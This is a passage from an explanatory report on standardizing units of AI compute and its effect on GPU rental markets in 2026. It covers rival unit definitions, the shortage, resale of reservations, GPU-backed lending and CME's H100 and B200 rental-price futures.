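A customer can't rely on either total. In the earlier estimates for an 8-billion-parameter model, an H20 did 0.15 times as much work as an H100 when reading prompts, 0.44 times as much when writing for 100 users and 1.19 times as much when writing for one. Someone who bought South's 95 units would get the work of 35, 64 or 139 H100s, depending on the job.

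### Rival definitions

Li and colleagues found at least five different uses of the name SCU, as well as similar units with other names. This table lists the units they describe, and its last column is derived from the two chips' specifications.

| Unit | What it measures | Value of an H20-hour in H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| "One degree of compute", from the Chinese company DataCanvas | 312 trillion FLOP per second at FP16, for one hour | 0.15 |
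| Normalized Compute Unit, in a proposal called COIL | 20 kilowatt-hours of certified computing | 0.57, at the chips' rated power |
| D-PIN SCU, from Li and colleagues | Weighted average of five properties | 0.75 |
| Eric Kohlenberg's SCU | Weighted sum of GPU speed, CPU speed, memory size and memory bandwidth | 0.76, with the same CPUs |

The last two values are close only by coincidence. Kohlenberg's formula gives GPU speed a weight of 50% and memory bandwidth a weight of 20%, but it adds up the raw numbers before comparing them with the H100's. The H100's speed is 989 trillion FLOP per second and its bandwidth is 3,350 gigabytes per second, so bandwidth makes up 56% of the H100's score. If the formula measured bandwidth in terabytes per second, that figure would be 3.35 and would hardly affect the score, and the H20's coefficient would drop from 0.76 to 0.20.

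Li and colleagues also write that CME Group's planned compute futures use the SCU, with preset coefficients for other chips, but the contract terms don't support this. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) lists one contract for the H100 and another for the B200, so CME doesn't need a coefficient to convert between them. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or about a month on one GPU. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* gives the same terms, and neither document mentions an SCU. The unit may belong to an earlier design, since Li and colleagues also give the 730 GPU-hour figure and say that initial disclosures in May had contract sizes in SCUs.

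### D-PIN and deliverable compute

D-PIN is a network of AI machines in ordinary city buildings. The Shanghai company KunlunMeta develops it, and the company's researchers wrote the paper. They argue that a chip's specifications show only what it could do in ideal conditions, while customers should pay for what the machine can deliver at the time. Their system adds up the coefficients of a machine's chips and then multiplies the total by four corrections:

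- **Links:** 0.95 if fast links connect all eight GPUs directly, falling to 0.50 for GPUs that communicate over a public network.
- **Heat:** the chips' actual clock speed divided by their rated speed, because hot chips slow down.
- **Faults:** the share of memory or of processing units that still works, whichever is smaller.
- **Load:** the share of the machine that nobody is using.

A machine with eight H100s starts at 8 units, and the correction for links reduces this to 7.6. If heat lowers the clock speed to 90% of its rating and other customers are using a quarter of the machine, 5.1 units are left to rent. Software takes readings every one to ten seconds, and the shortest billing period is a minute.

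Operators could still exaggerate what their machines can do, so the network sends them test calculations at random. Cheating doesn't pay if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain:

chance of a check × chance that the check catches the cheat × penalty ≥ gain from cheating

In the paper's example, an operator who overstates capacity by 20% gains about 480 yuan in a day, and a check catches 90% of cheats. If the penalty is permanent exclusion, which means 880,000 yuan in lost income, a 0.06% chance of a check each day is enough to deter cheating. If the operator loses only a deposit, the chance has to be roughly 50% for a deposit of 1,000 yuan, or 5% for 10,000 yuan. Checks can therefore be rare only if operators are identified and cheats can be kept from rejoining.

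The calibration is unfinished. Li and colleagues took the five weights from industry experience. They propose an algorithm that would fit the weights to measured speeds, but they have not yet run it on a complete set of measurements. For most chips, KunlunMeta publishes coefficients from its own benchmarks, which outsiders can't reproduce, and some are far from what the five-property formula gives:

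| Chip | Coefficient from the formula | Published coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.55 | 0.89 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| MetaX C500 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

Li and colleagues treat these gaps as evidence that specifications can't measure deliverable compute. They may be right, but bad weights or an unusual choice of benchmarks would also produce gaps. The benchmarks lower the value of both American chips and raise the value of both Chinese ones. Li and colleagues note this pattern and say only the internal records could explain it.

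The validation covers one site in Shanghai, with ten machines of eight GPUs each, during a trial in August 2026. The site had 59.5 units, and its GPUs were busy 78% of the time on average. Over 720 hours that comes to about 33,400 unit-hours, and the company billed for about 33,000. By the company's own count, then, the bills did not exceed what the machines could supply. The trial did not test whether a unit on one machine does as much work as a unit on another, which a buyer would also need to know. The calculation also sets the heat and fault corrections to 1, so it provides little evidence of how well those corrections work.

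Even the total of 59.5 combines two methods, because three of the ten machines contain chips that KunlunMeta had not benchmarked. One of these machines has AMD's MI308X, a version of the MI300X with the same memory and less than a fifth of its arithmetic speed. The formula gives the MI308X a coefficient of 1.12, while the MI300X has a published coefficient of 0.89. At a fixed price per unit, customers would pay 26% more for the slower chip. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in coefficients comes from mixing the two methods and does not reflect a real difference in performance.

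The authors also say that their unit measures what goes into a job and does not guarantee any rate of output, so customers choosing hardware still need benchmarks for their own tasks. D-PIN could help the operator of a mixed network schedule work and detect faulty machines, but it is not yet a unit that strangers could trade.

### Earlier units for cloud computing

Cloud companies tried standard units long before the AI boom. Amazon defined its EC2 Compute Unit as the capacity of a 1.0 to 1.2 GHz Opteron or Xeon processor from 2006 or 2007, so that customers could compare the machines it rented. According to Li and colleagues, hardware changed so quickly that Amazon moved towards counting virtual CPUs, which are shares of a physical processor. Microsoft's Azure Compute Unit gives one old type of machine a score of 100 and a newer type 160 to 190 per virtual CPU, but Microsoft offers the scores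 only as guidance. Both units measure only processor performance, and each applies only within its own company's cloud.

The American company 6fusion tried to cover more with its Workload Allocation Cube, which combined measures of processing, memory, storage and data traffic into one number. It did not become an industry standard either.

From 2014, companies could buy and sell spare computing power on the Deutsche Börse Cloud Exchange. Its founders hoped to add futures and options, but it closed in 2016. Its chief executive, Randolf Roth, said that standardizing CPUs had proved too difficult and that connecting different types of cloud capacity had cost too much, according to The Economist's *How to turn compute into a financial asset* (2026).

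This is the closest historical support for the argument about the missing unit, although it rests on one executive's explanation of why the business failed. Today's futures projects have an easier task. A few Nvidia chips dominate the AI rental market, so an exchange can write a contract for one of them. If the contract settles in cash, nobody has to connect different clouds.

### Does the unit have to come before the market?

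In *The Compute Market Is Building in the Wrong Order*, Dave Friedman argues that today's projects are still skipping a necessary step. In most commodity markets, he says, a government agency first establishes how to measure the good, then regulators write rules, and exchanges design contracts last. In the US, that agency is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which developed the calibration standards for natural gas meters so that a buyer can check that a delivery contains the agreed amount of energy. NIST's handbook on commercial measuring devices, which covers grain scales and petrol pumps, dates from 1949.

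Friedman wants NIST to do the same for compute. NIST would define a unit as a weighted average of arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, interconnect speed and energy efficiency, relative to a fixed reference machine. It would also publish hardware classes that buyers and sellers could cite in contracts, along with tests to verify what a seller delivers.

He expects a productive technical debate about whether memory bandwidth should have a weight of 25% or 30%, but the choice would also affect how much chip owners earn. Starting from Li and colleagues' weights, moving five percentage points from FP16 speed to memory bandwidth raises the H20's coefficient from 0.75 to 0.81, so H20 owners would earn 7% more at a fixed price per unit. Chip makers and data-centre owners would lobby for the weights that favoured them.

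Silicon Data supplies the indices for CME's futures and also sells a benchmark for comparing clusters. The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* reports that Silicon Data's investors include CME and several trading firms, among them DRW and Jump. These ties are a reason to prefer a neutral agency.

But NIST could not remove the underlying difficulty. A unit of energy works for gas because buyers mostly want heat, whereas compute buyers want different mixtures of speed, memory and links. Friedman says a unit must mean the same thing whichever chip supplies it, and no fixed weighting of these features can do that for every job.

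The history is also less tidy than Friedman's sequence, because trade in gas and electricity began with imperfect standards that improved later. He mentions that companies sold gas by volume for decades before they settled on energy content. US wholesale electricity markets opened in the 1990s, but the law he cites for NIST's work on the power grid dates from 2007. Most accounts blame the California energy crisis of 2000–2001 more on scarce supply, badly designed market rules and manipulation than on inconsistent measurement and verification, to which Friedman attributes it.

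Friedman expects compute to develop in that order too, with some difficulty. He thinks the lack of a common unit is a greater risk for exchanges and anyone signing long contracts than for publishers of price indexes. An index for one chip is useful without a common unit, and its publisher can add another when a new chip arrives.

### The AI Action Plan and NIST

Friedman places some hope in the Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published that July. The plan says that companies often have to sign long contracts with hyperscalers for large amounts of compute, which most academics and many start-ups can't afford, and that America has solved this problem for other goods with spot and forward markets. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, quotes the plan as saying that the government can "accelerate the maturation of a healthy financial market for compute". It would do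 so with industry, NIST, the White House science office and a National Science Foundation programme that gives researchers access to compute.

Friedman says the plan "explicitly puts NIST in the lead", but the passage lists NIST as one of several partners and does not call for it to define a unit. The plan is also not binding.

NIST does not appear to have published a unit of compute since then, and its recent work on AI standards concerns other questions. In a notice renaming its AI consortium, NIST (2026) described the group's purpose as developing guidelines and standards for measuring AI, but measuring an AI system's behaviour is a different task from measuring the capacity of the machine it runs on. A January report from NIST (2026) covers how to judge whether AI standards have any effect.

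China has moved faster. Li and colleagues cite a national standard for measuring distributed computing, which took effect on 1 November 2026, and an industry standard for comparing different kinds of hardware, which took effect in June. For national statistics, Chinese officials rate every machine by its peak speed with 32-bit numbers and collect the figures every quarter. This is adequate for estimating how much hardware a province has, but as a basis for trade it would have the same faults as any other count of FLOP.

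### Moving from the H100 to the B200

Friedman's most practical concern is that a chip can go out of date during a long contract. Nvidia brings out a new generation roughly every two years. To keep a hedge after a futures contract expires, a trader normally "rolls" it by closing the old contract and opening one for a later month. This is easy when both contracts cover the same good. If trade in H100 futures dries up, the trader has to roll into B200 futures, and Friedman points out that there is no agreed ratio for converting H100-hours into B200-hours.

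Suppose a provider owns 1,000 H100s and has sold 1,000 H100 contracts to protect a month's rental income. To replace them with B200 contracts, it has to decide how many to sell. The B200's FP16 speed is about 2.3 times the H100's, so converting by speed gives about 440 contracts. If the B200 rents for $5 an hour and the H100 for $2.50, converting by price gives 500.

Neither figure is necessarily right, because the right size for the hedge depends on how the two rents move together. Suppose the H100's rent usually changes by 20 cents when the B200's changes by $1. If the B200's rent falls by $1, the provider loses 1,000 × 730 × $0.20, or $146,000, in rent. Selling 200 B200 contracts would earn that back. With 440 contracts, if the B200's rent rose by $1, the provider would lose $321,200 on the futures and earn only $146,000 more in rent.

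A technical standard alone therefore would not solve the rolling problem. Traders need price records for both chips, which they can get from separate indices. CME's August plan was to list both contracts for 36 months ahead, so a provider could move gradually from one to the other. But the relationship between the two rents could change just as customers switch to the newer chip, when past prices are least helpful.

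The value of old chips is hard to predict. In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that once its Blackwell chips, which include the B200, were shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away". Hopper is the H100's generation. But H100 rental prices rose sharply the following winter because demand for compute grew faster than supply. A lender that had written off its H100 collateral would have greatly undervalued it.

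A standard unit also goes out of date when its reference chip does. Li and colleagues prove that changing the reference leaves the relative values of all chips unchanged, but only if the new reference differs from the old one by the same ratio in every property. Real chips rarely meet that condition. If the H200 replaced the H100 as the reference and the weights stayed the same, an H20 would count for 0.67 H100s instead of 0.75. North and South from the earlier example would then have almost exactly the same total.

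Raising each of the five ratios to the power of its weight and multiplying the results would avoid this problem, because the reference chip would cancel out of any comparison. But under that formula the H20 is worth 0.52 H100s, so the parties would have to agree on the type of average as well as the weights. Li and colleagues plan eventually to replace the reference chip with fixed round numbers, such as 1,000 trillion FLOP per second. The unit would then no longer depend on a product that Nvidia will stop selling, but the switch would change the chips' relative values again.

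### Guaranteed service instead of a hardware unit

A reader commenting on Friedman's article draws the opposite lesson from electricity, arguing that dispatch made it interchangeable, rather than a published measurement standard. In dispatch, grid operators such as PJM in the eastern US coordinate very different machines, including gas, nuclear and wind plants, and keep the supply reliable, so customers don't care which one supplies them. A similar system for compute could send each request to any suitable GPU and guarantee the customer a certain speed and reliability. Contracts would then specify that service instead of a chip.

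A contract might promise that a named open-weight model will answer 1,000 requests a minute, start each answer within half a second and be available 99.9% of the time. The provider could use 20 H100s this year and eight B200s next year. The customer would not need to know, and nobody would have to replace the contract or agree on a conversion rate between the two chips. Lenders could also accept the income from such contracts as security, instead of chips that lose value.

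Under a contract for a particular model and answer length, the provider handles the conversion between machines. It is well placed to do this because it knows the job and can test its own machines. But the contract doesn't cover compute in general, so it can't be exchanged for one with a different model or answer length, and a customer who changes models needs a new one. Compute is also harder to standardize than electricity because outputs from different hardware aren't physically identical. The case for these contracts is limited to inference. A training run often needs particular hardware and software for weeks, so a provider can't simply send each step to whichever machine is free.

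Electricity had a precise unit of energy before anyone built a modern power market. Dispatch, in which grid operators decide how much each plant generates, made a megawatt-hour from one plant as useful as one from another, and meters recorded how much each customer received. A compute service would also need a way to make work from different machines equally useful, and it would need tests of speed, reliability and accuracy in place of the meter.

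### Several grades instead of one unit

Grading goods is a more modest aim than converting them all into a universal unit. Grain inspectors had to decide which loads of wheat could share a bin, but not how many bushels of oats equal a bushel of wheat. A grading system for compute could likewise keep the H100 and the B200 as separate goods and group the providers of each by quality.

CCIR, which publishes prices for rented GPUs, sorts them into three grades, and the same model of GPU can appear in any of them. In the top grade, customers get machines to themselves, the best networks, and extras such as managed operations and help with regulated work. In the middle grade, customers also get dedicated machines, but with basic support and no managed operations. CCIR says most spending on training goes to this grade. The bottom grade covers shared sites and marketplaces with networks of varying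 quality.

Different customers want different amounts of detail, as 0xmoonletter, in *Breadth or Depth*, points out. AI labs negotiate over technical details and want contracts that fit their needs exactly. Speculators want one busy contract in which they can trade large amounts without moving the price. Smaller customers want a simple number that they can compare and budget with. The newsletter expects three layers to develop:

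1. A main contract for the most widely used chip, with a specified network and quality grade.
2. Contracts for better or worse grades, at a premium or discount to the main one.
3. Private agreements for customers with exact requirements, which use the grades to settle disputes.

As in the oil market, the premiums could change from month to month without anyone revising the main contract or a table of coefficients.

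Grades have their own weaknesses. Someone has to inspect providers regularly, and a provider that barely qualifies has no reason to improve unless it can reach the next grade. The main contract would also move to a new chip with each hardware generation, as 0xmoonletter acknowledges, so traders would still have to roll their hedges. And a customer cannot tell from a network-quality grade whether 64 linked machines are free this weekend.

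## How the missing unit affects who gets compute

For much of 2026, finding an available machine was harder than comparing two of them. Providers chose customers by contract length, size of advance payment and credit rating as well as by price.

### How companies shared out compute

The largest AI companies reserved capacity years ahead. Smalera (2026), in *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI's exposure may be different*, lists OpenAI's commitments as $38 billion over seven years with Amazon, more than $300 billion over five years with Oracle and a reported $250 billion with Microsoft. Smalera describes these as take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer pays even for machines it doesn't use. According to the consulting firm BCG, customers commit to about 92% of new data-centre capacity before it is built.

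Other customers had to wait or accept worse terms. SemiAnalysis found in the spring that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) reports that by July only a few neoclouds still offered one-year rentals, and some of those required full payment in advance. For a customer that borrows at 10%, paying for a year in advance instead of month by month adds about 5% to the cost. Start-ups often had to rent fewer GPUs than they needed, use a different chip or wait much longer to start.

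AI companies that sold flat-rate subscriptions also rationed their own customers' use. When demand was high, they imposed usage limits, made users queue or slowed the service, according to BCG. In April 2026, Anthropic began moving business customers to a fee of $20 per user plus a charge per token, and linked the change to its shortage of compute.

Inside these companies, managers decide which projects get machines. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2025 that its senior leaders split compute between research and products. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said the company is making "tough trades" between projects because it has too little compute, according to *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48% in Two Months*.

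Nvidia influences who gets capacity through its loan guarantees as well as its chip sales. In August it announced a $105 billion guarantee for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, and OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

### The 2026 shortage

The hourly price of renting a B200 GPU almost quadrupled between March and December, according to an index published by Ornn, a compute-trading platform. The figures below come from the investor Tunguz, 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), and 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026).

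| Date in 2026 | B200, per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| Early March | $2.31 |
| Mid-April | $4.95 |
| Early September | $6.75 |
| Early December | $8.92 |

Older chips became more expensive too. Ornn's H100 price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, because companies that couldn't get newer chips rented H100s instead.

SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage to fast-growing use of AI agents and image and video generators while supply was also constrained. Memory chips cost four to five times as much as a year earlier, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some operators then postponed or abandoned new clusters. Nishball and colleagues say that chip production was the main limit on supply early in the year and that financing had become a major obstacle by July.

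Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips began falling in November and were down 30% to 40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), which cites The Information. Hourly prices fell much less. New US export rules had left more chips available in the American market, while higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres had reduced demand.

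The lack of a standard unit could have sent the available machines to the wrong users, by making offers hard to compare, reservations hard to resell, the most valuable uses hard to see, or capacity hard to borrow against. But it can't explain why the shortage came and went, because compute had no standard unit before, during or after it. A one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025, machines were almost impossible to find in March 2026, and The Information reported unsold servers in late November.

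### Comparing offers

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of a good and buyers don't. His main example was used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad one. The same reasoning applies to GPU clusters with identical chips, as in this example with invented prices per GPU-hour:

| | Cost to the provider | Value to the customer |
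|---|---|---|
| Good cluster | $2.40 | $3.00 |
| Bad cluster | $1.20 | $1.50 |

If half the clusters are good and customers can't tell which, they will pay at most $2.25, the value of an average cluster. This doesn't cover the cost of a good cluster, so the good providers leave. Customers realise that only bad clusters remain, and the price falls to $1.50 or less. Nobody rents a good cluster, even though it is worth more to customers than it costs to provide. The good providers stay only if at least 60% of clusters are good, because an average cluster is then worth at least $2.40, enough to cover their costs.

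Compute has the kind of hidden differences Akerlof described. Clusters built from the same parts can differ by around 10% in training speed. BCG notes that the quoted price often leaves out downtime, set-up time and the work of tuning the network.

But good providers did not leave the market in 2026, when customers rented almost everything, good and bad. Customers also have protections that a used-car buyer may lack. Someone who rents by the hour can test a machine and return it the same day, and an AI lab that signs a five-year contract often helps to design the cluster. Akerlof pointed out that guarantees and brand names can keep such markets working. The customers most at risk are probably those who need a few dozen machines for a year and have no engineers to test them. They would benefit from published tests for each chip, but they could not use a rate for converting H100-hours into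 B200-hours to work out which H100 cluster was good.

Some price differences have nothing to do with quality. Until late November, SpaceX charged $15 to $15.50 per GPU-hour for small clusters of Blackwell chips, while large customers such as Anthropic and Google paid about $10 to $12, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Small customers paid at least 25% more, although a large cluster should if anything be worth more per GPU, because they had few other suppliers to choose from. When supply improved, SpaceX cut the price for small customers to roughly what large customers were paying.

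### Reselling reservations

In October 2026, Jasper Zhang, chief executive of the GPU software company Hyperbolic, proposed a market where companies could resell reservations they no longer need. EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026) reports his argument that futures can protect a company against price changes but can't find another user for its machines.

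Suppose a company reserves 64 H100s for a year at $2.35 an hour each, which comes to $1.32 million, and cancels its project after six months. It still owes about $660,000. If it can resell the remaining time at $2 an hour, it gets back about $560,000 and loses about $100,000. The new customer gets six months on a cluster without signing a year-long contract.

Businesses use as little as 5% of some of the GPU clusters they own or rent, according to the software company Cast.AI, which BCG cites. This is an extreme case, and AI labs probably use much more of theirs. BCG says customers with unused reservations can do little with them except sell them back to the original provider.

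Resale works on at least one platform. SF Compute says its customers recover 25% of what they spend, on average, by selling idle time. At $4.50 per GPU-hour, that lowers the net price to about $3.38. These are the company's own figures, and its customers may have chosen the platform because they expected to resell. But the platform sells time in eight-GPU nodes under one set of rules, which suggests that a marketplace can standardize its own product without a unit that covers all compute.

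The change between spring and December is better evidence about what holds resale back. In the spring, customers with on-demand machines kept them even as prices rose, and AI labs renewed contracts on old H100s and H200s, according to SemiAnalysis. A few renters sublet, but most seem to have feared that they wouldn't find another machine later. In early December, brokers told The Information that AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out spare servers (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one well-known start-up was already doing so despite earning tens of millions of dollars a month.

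Holders had become more willing to sell because compute was easier to replace, although nobody had introduced a new unit in the meantime. They still relied on brokers and private conversations. A standard resale contract would make selling quicker and cheaper, but it needs the original provider's consent, which a provider may refuse if it would rather sell its own spare machines.

The cost of moving data can also keep a customer in one place. Suppose a company can save $1 per GPU-hour, or about $10,800 in total, by moving a week's work on 64 GPUs to another provider. If the job needs 500 terabytes of data and the old provider charges 5 cents a gigabyte to send it, the transfer costs $25,000. BCG says that transfer fees can wipe out the savings from moving between regions. A standard unit would not lower those fees.

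Reluctance to supply competitors seems to matter less than one might expect. SpaceX develops its own AI models and still rents chips to Anthropic and Google, though either side can end the contracts with 90 days' notice. When Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, SpaceX offered them to new customers for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, when the market rate was $6.53. Both companies could deal in H200-hours, so they could trade a very large block of compute without converting between chips.

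### Finding the most valuable uses

A public price helps a company decide whether its own use of a machine is worth more than someone else's. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quotes Ty Greenberg, a co-founder of the compliance company Caffrey.AI, as saying that compute has "no single, readily observable" price.

Price reports from late November show how confusing this can be. In the week to 28 November, the B200's rent rose 4.7% to $9.52 while the B300's fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). SpaceX was cutting its price for small clusters, but Elon Musk said large training clusters were still getting more expensive. Prices for multi-year contracts were falling sharply, while hourly price indices held fairly steady. A provider could use these reports to justify either building another data centre or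 holding off.

A standard unit would remove little of this confusion. The B200 and B300 already have separate prices that anyone can compare. Even if every machine were identical, prices for an hour today and for the next three years would still move differently, as oil prices do when traders expect a shortage to end. Cluster size would also still matter.

Secrecy about privately negotiated prices is a bigger obstacle than the missing unit. BCG says data-centre companies have had little reason to support open benchmarks. If they reported the price, length and size of their H100 and B200 contracts, the public would learn much more about prices, even without a new unit.

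Long contracts keep compute out of the open market, but they don't necessarily keep it from the users who value it most. An AI lab might pay $2 an hour for a machine that a drug company would rent for $5. If the lab knows about the drug company's offer and its contract allows subletting, it can make $3 an hour by subletting the machine, so it will keep the machine only if its own use is worth at least $5 an hour. Secrecy and resale restrictions therefore do more harm than the length of the contract.

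Usage limits on AI subscriptions come from flat fees, not from the missing unit. AI companies could already count tokens and charge for them, but many chose flat fees, which encourage customers to use more. When compute ran short, some of those companies changed their prices and kept the same unit. The committees that allocate compute inside AI labs also have a usable unit, since a lab can test its own machines on its own jobs. Their decisions are hard because nobody knows which research projects will succeed. Managers could use a market price to estimate what they would earn by renting the machines out, but not what the research is worth.

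### Borrowing against compute

Most lenders want a neocloud to have a long contract with a customer that is almost certain to pay. Nishball and colleagues report that CoreWeave's ordinary five-year bonds yield about 10%, while it paid 5.9% on part of an $8.5 billion loan that Meta backed. On $1 billion of debt, the difference is about $41 million a year in interest.

A neocloud can therefore borrow more cheaply if it rents a whole cluster to one large company for five years. If it wants to serve 50 start-ups on short contracts, it pays a higher interest rate or may not get a loan at all. Lenders' caution is one reason smaller customers struggled to find short rentals even when they had the money.

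A standard unit might not make lenders less cautious, because they still wouldn't know what a GPU will earn in three years. According to BCG, the H100's hourly rent fell from around $8 in early 2024 to $1.96 in late 2025, then rose to $2.64 by April 2026. These prices were all for the same chip, so a lender could measure its capacity perfectly and still lose money when rents fall.

Machines are also hard to value after a borrower fails. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion debt deal that lets lenders take over a 200,000-GPU cluster from Musk's AI company xAI and rent it to others. The cluster's value would depend on how well it was running and whether the engineers who knew its faults had stayed. Lenders can't see this from outside, so regular inspections would help them more than a conversion coefficient.

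BCG estimates that reliable futures prices for GPUs and GPU rental would save data-centre companies about $26 billion a year in interest between 2026 and 2030. It compares the interest on investment-grade loans with the interest on loans to companies such as CoreWeave and xAI, and appears to assume that futures would close the gap. Some of the gap must reflect other risks, such as dependence on one or two customers. Futures on individual chips could also provide some of the benefit without a common unit.

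Nvidia also reassures lenders by guaranteeing that, for about six years, it will rent a neocloud's machines at agreed prices if nobody else will. In return, it takes part of the income above those prices. In an example from Nishball and colleagues, Nvidia guarantees $3.68 per GPU-hour for a GB300 in the first year and a customer pays $6.75. If Nvidia's share is 40% of the extra $3.07, it gets $1.23 and the neocloud keeps $5.52. The neocloud can then offer shorter rentals, because the lender relies on Nvidia's credit. This arrangement makes access to compute depend more on Nvidia, and it shows that lenders mainly need someone to bear the price risk.

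### Iron ore, radio spectrum and housing

Iron ore had a clear unit long before it had an open market. Mining companies and steelmakers often quoted a price for each 1% of iron in a dry tonne. At $1 for each 1%, a dry tonne with 62% iron cost $62 before adjustments for impurities. Yet for decades, until about 2010, a few large mining companies and their biggest customers set most prices in private annual negotiations.

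Chinese demand led more iron ore to trade outside the annual contracts, which let publishers report a daily price for ore of a standard quality. When that price moved far from the annual one, one side always had a reason to abandon the deal, and in 2010 the largest miners switched to shorter contracts based on published prices. The unit helped publishers compare cargoes, but it hadn't been enough to make prices public. Compute also has a few very large suppliers and customers, so even with a good unit it could still trade mostly in private.

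Radio spectrum has no standard unit either. A licence to use certain frequencies in New York can't replace one for other frequencies in Texas, and low frequencies reach further than high ones. Analysts compare licences by price per megahertz per person covered, but this varies so much between frequencies that it is only a rough guide. The US government has nevertheless sold licences by auction since 1994, and phone companies work out what each one is worth to them. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) cites both oil futures and spectrum auctions as models for compute, though only oil futures depend on a standard good.

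Houses are even less alike. Buyers visit them, surveyors inspect them, and many countries publish the prices of past sales. Lenders use the prices of similar houses nearby to decide how much to lend, often for 25 or 30 years. Housing markets have serious problems, including limits on construction that keep prices high, but buyers with different needs still find different houses without a standard unit of housing.

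The comparison with housing also shows that a missing unit matters more the shorter the rental. Selling a house can take months, and fees can come to several percent of the price. A family that stays for ten years can accept this, but a company with three spare weeks on a GPU cluster can't, because the three weeks would be over before the sale was complete. A standard unit would help by letting buyers accept a machine without inspecting it.

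### How much the missing unit explains

No published estimate isolates the cost of lacking a standard unit for compute. BCG puts the possible gain from a more open and liquid compute market at up to $140 billion a year, or about 6% of the $2.3 trillion market it expects in 2030. Most of that estimate comes from a rule of thumb that traders can capture 3% to 4% of any industry's value by exploiting its inefficiencies. The rule also covers industries with standard units, so it can't show what compute loses by not having one.

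The evidence suggests the missing unit explains a small part of who went without compute in 2026. It did not cause the shortage of chips, the flat-rate subscriptions or the choices AI labs made between research projects. Large customers could negotiate for specific chips and test them. Lenders worried mainly about future rents and whether customers would pay.

The lack of a standard unit probably most affects companies that need tens or hundreds of GPUs for a few weeks or months. They are too small to negotiate for a custom cluster, and checking each offer costs a lot relative to what they spend. The same is true of companies trying to resell short reservations. Even for these companies, standard contracts and tests for two or three common chips would solve much of the problem, and a unit for comparing all machines would add little.

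## Futures on the rental price of one chip

An exchange can avoid the need for a universal unit by listing a futures contract on the rental price of one chip and settling it in cash. When the contract expires, one side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and a published index of that chip's rental price. Nobody has to work out how many H100-hours equal a B200-hour or hand over a machine.

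Suppose a chatbot company buys one contract for 730 GPU-hours at $2.50, and the index ends the month at $3.00. The company receives 730 × $0.50, or $365. If the index ends at $2.20 instead, the company pays $219. It rents its machines separately, from any provider it likes. The CFTC expects most compute futures to settle in cash like this at first, because delivering machine time would be hard to organize.

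### CME's two contracts

On 11 August 2026, CME Group (2026) announced futures on the H100 and the B200, with a planned start on 5 October. The main terms come from CME Group's notice to traders:

| Term | Each contract |
|---|---|
| Quantity | 730 GPU-hours |
| Price | Dollars and cents per GPU-hour |
| Smallest price change | 1 cent, worth $7.30 |
| Months on offer | 36 consecutive months |
| End of trading | Last business day of the month |
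| Settlement | Cash |
| Fee for an electronic trade | $3.65 for members, $5.50 for others |
| Fee at cash settlement | $0.90 for members, $1.35 for others |

Each contract covers 730 hours, the length of an average month, so it is slightly off for any particular month. February usually has 672 hours, so someone who rents one GPU for all of February and holds one contract has about 9% too much cover.

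One H100 index stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, and at that price a contract covers about $2,000 of rent. A non-member who buys one and holds it to expiry pays CME $6.85 in fees, just under a cent per GPU-hour. Even with a broker's commission, a small company could afford to use the market. A lab that wanted to cover 50,000 GPUs for a year would need 600,000 contracts, and only a very busy market could fill that order without a large change in price.

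Silicon Data publishes a daily index for each chip. According to CME Group's *Compute Futures*, both indexes measure hourly on-demand rents at neoclouds and leave out hyperscalers. Leaving out hyperscalers makes each index easier to interpret. If half the prices in a sample were $3 and half were $9, the average would be $6. If the $9 prices later made up only a third of the sample, the average would drop to $5 although no company had changed its price.

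A narrow index suits fewer customers. Most rental business is in contracts of at least six months, and an on-demand index doesn't measure their prices. Companies that rent from Amazon or Google would also be hedging with other providers' prices.

Index publishers also have to choose between advertised prices and completed rentals. In mid-October, the median advertised H100 price was 79 cents above the index of actual neocloud rentals. On one CME contract, that gap would be worth $577. Traders can use either kind of price if the rules are clear, but the two can move differently. Providers often keep an advertised price unchanged for months while their machines fill up.

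### Rival contracts and indices

Other exchanges have formed similar partnerships with index publishers, as Wong and Graham (2026) describe in *The GPU compute index race begins*. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, is working with Ornn, the compute-trading platform. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported their deal in May. By late September, ICE had announced GPU futures but not a launch date, according to 정 (2026) in *엔비디아 GPU도 원유처럼 선물거래⋯美 당국, 출시 연기*.

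Nodal Exchange, best known for electricity futures, announced a competing plan with the index publisher Compute Desk on 3 September. Li and colleagues report that the plan covers Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, settles in cash and uses an index that complies with international and European rules for financial benchmarks. Hopper includes the H100, H200 and H20, so if a single contract covered the whole generation, Compute Desk would have to decide how to combine three rental prices. This is a smaller version of the conversion problem, and a separate contract for each chip avoids it.

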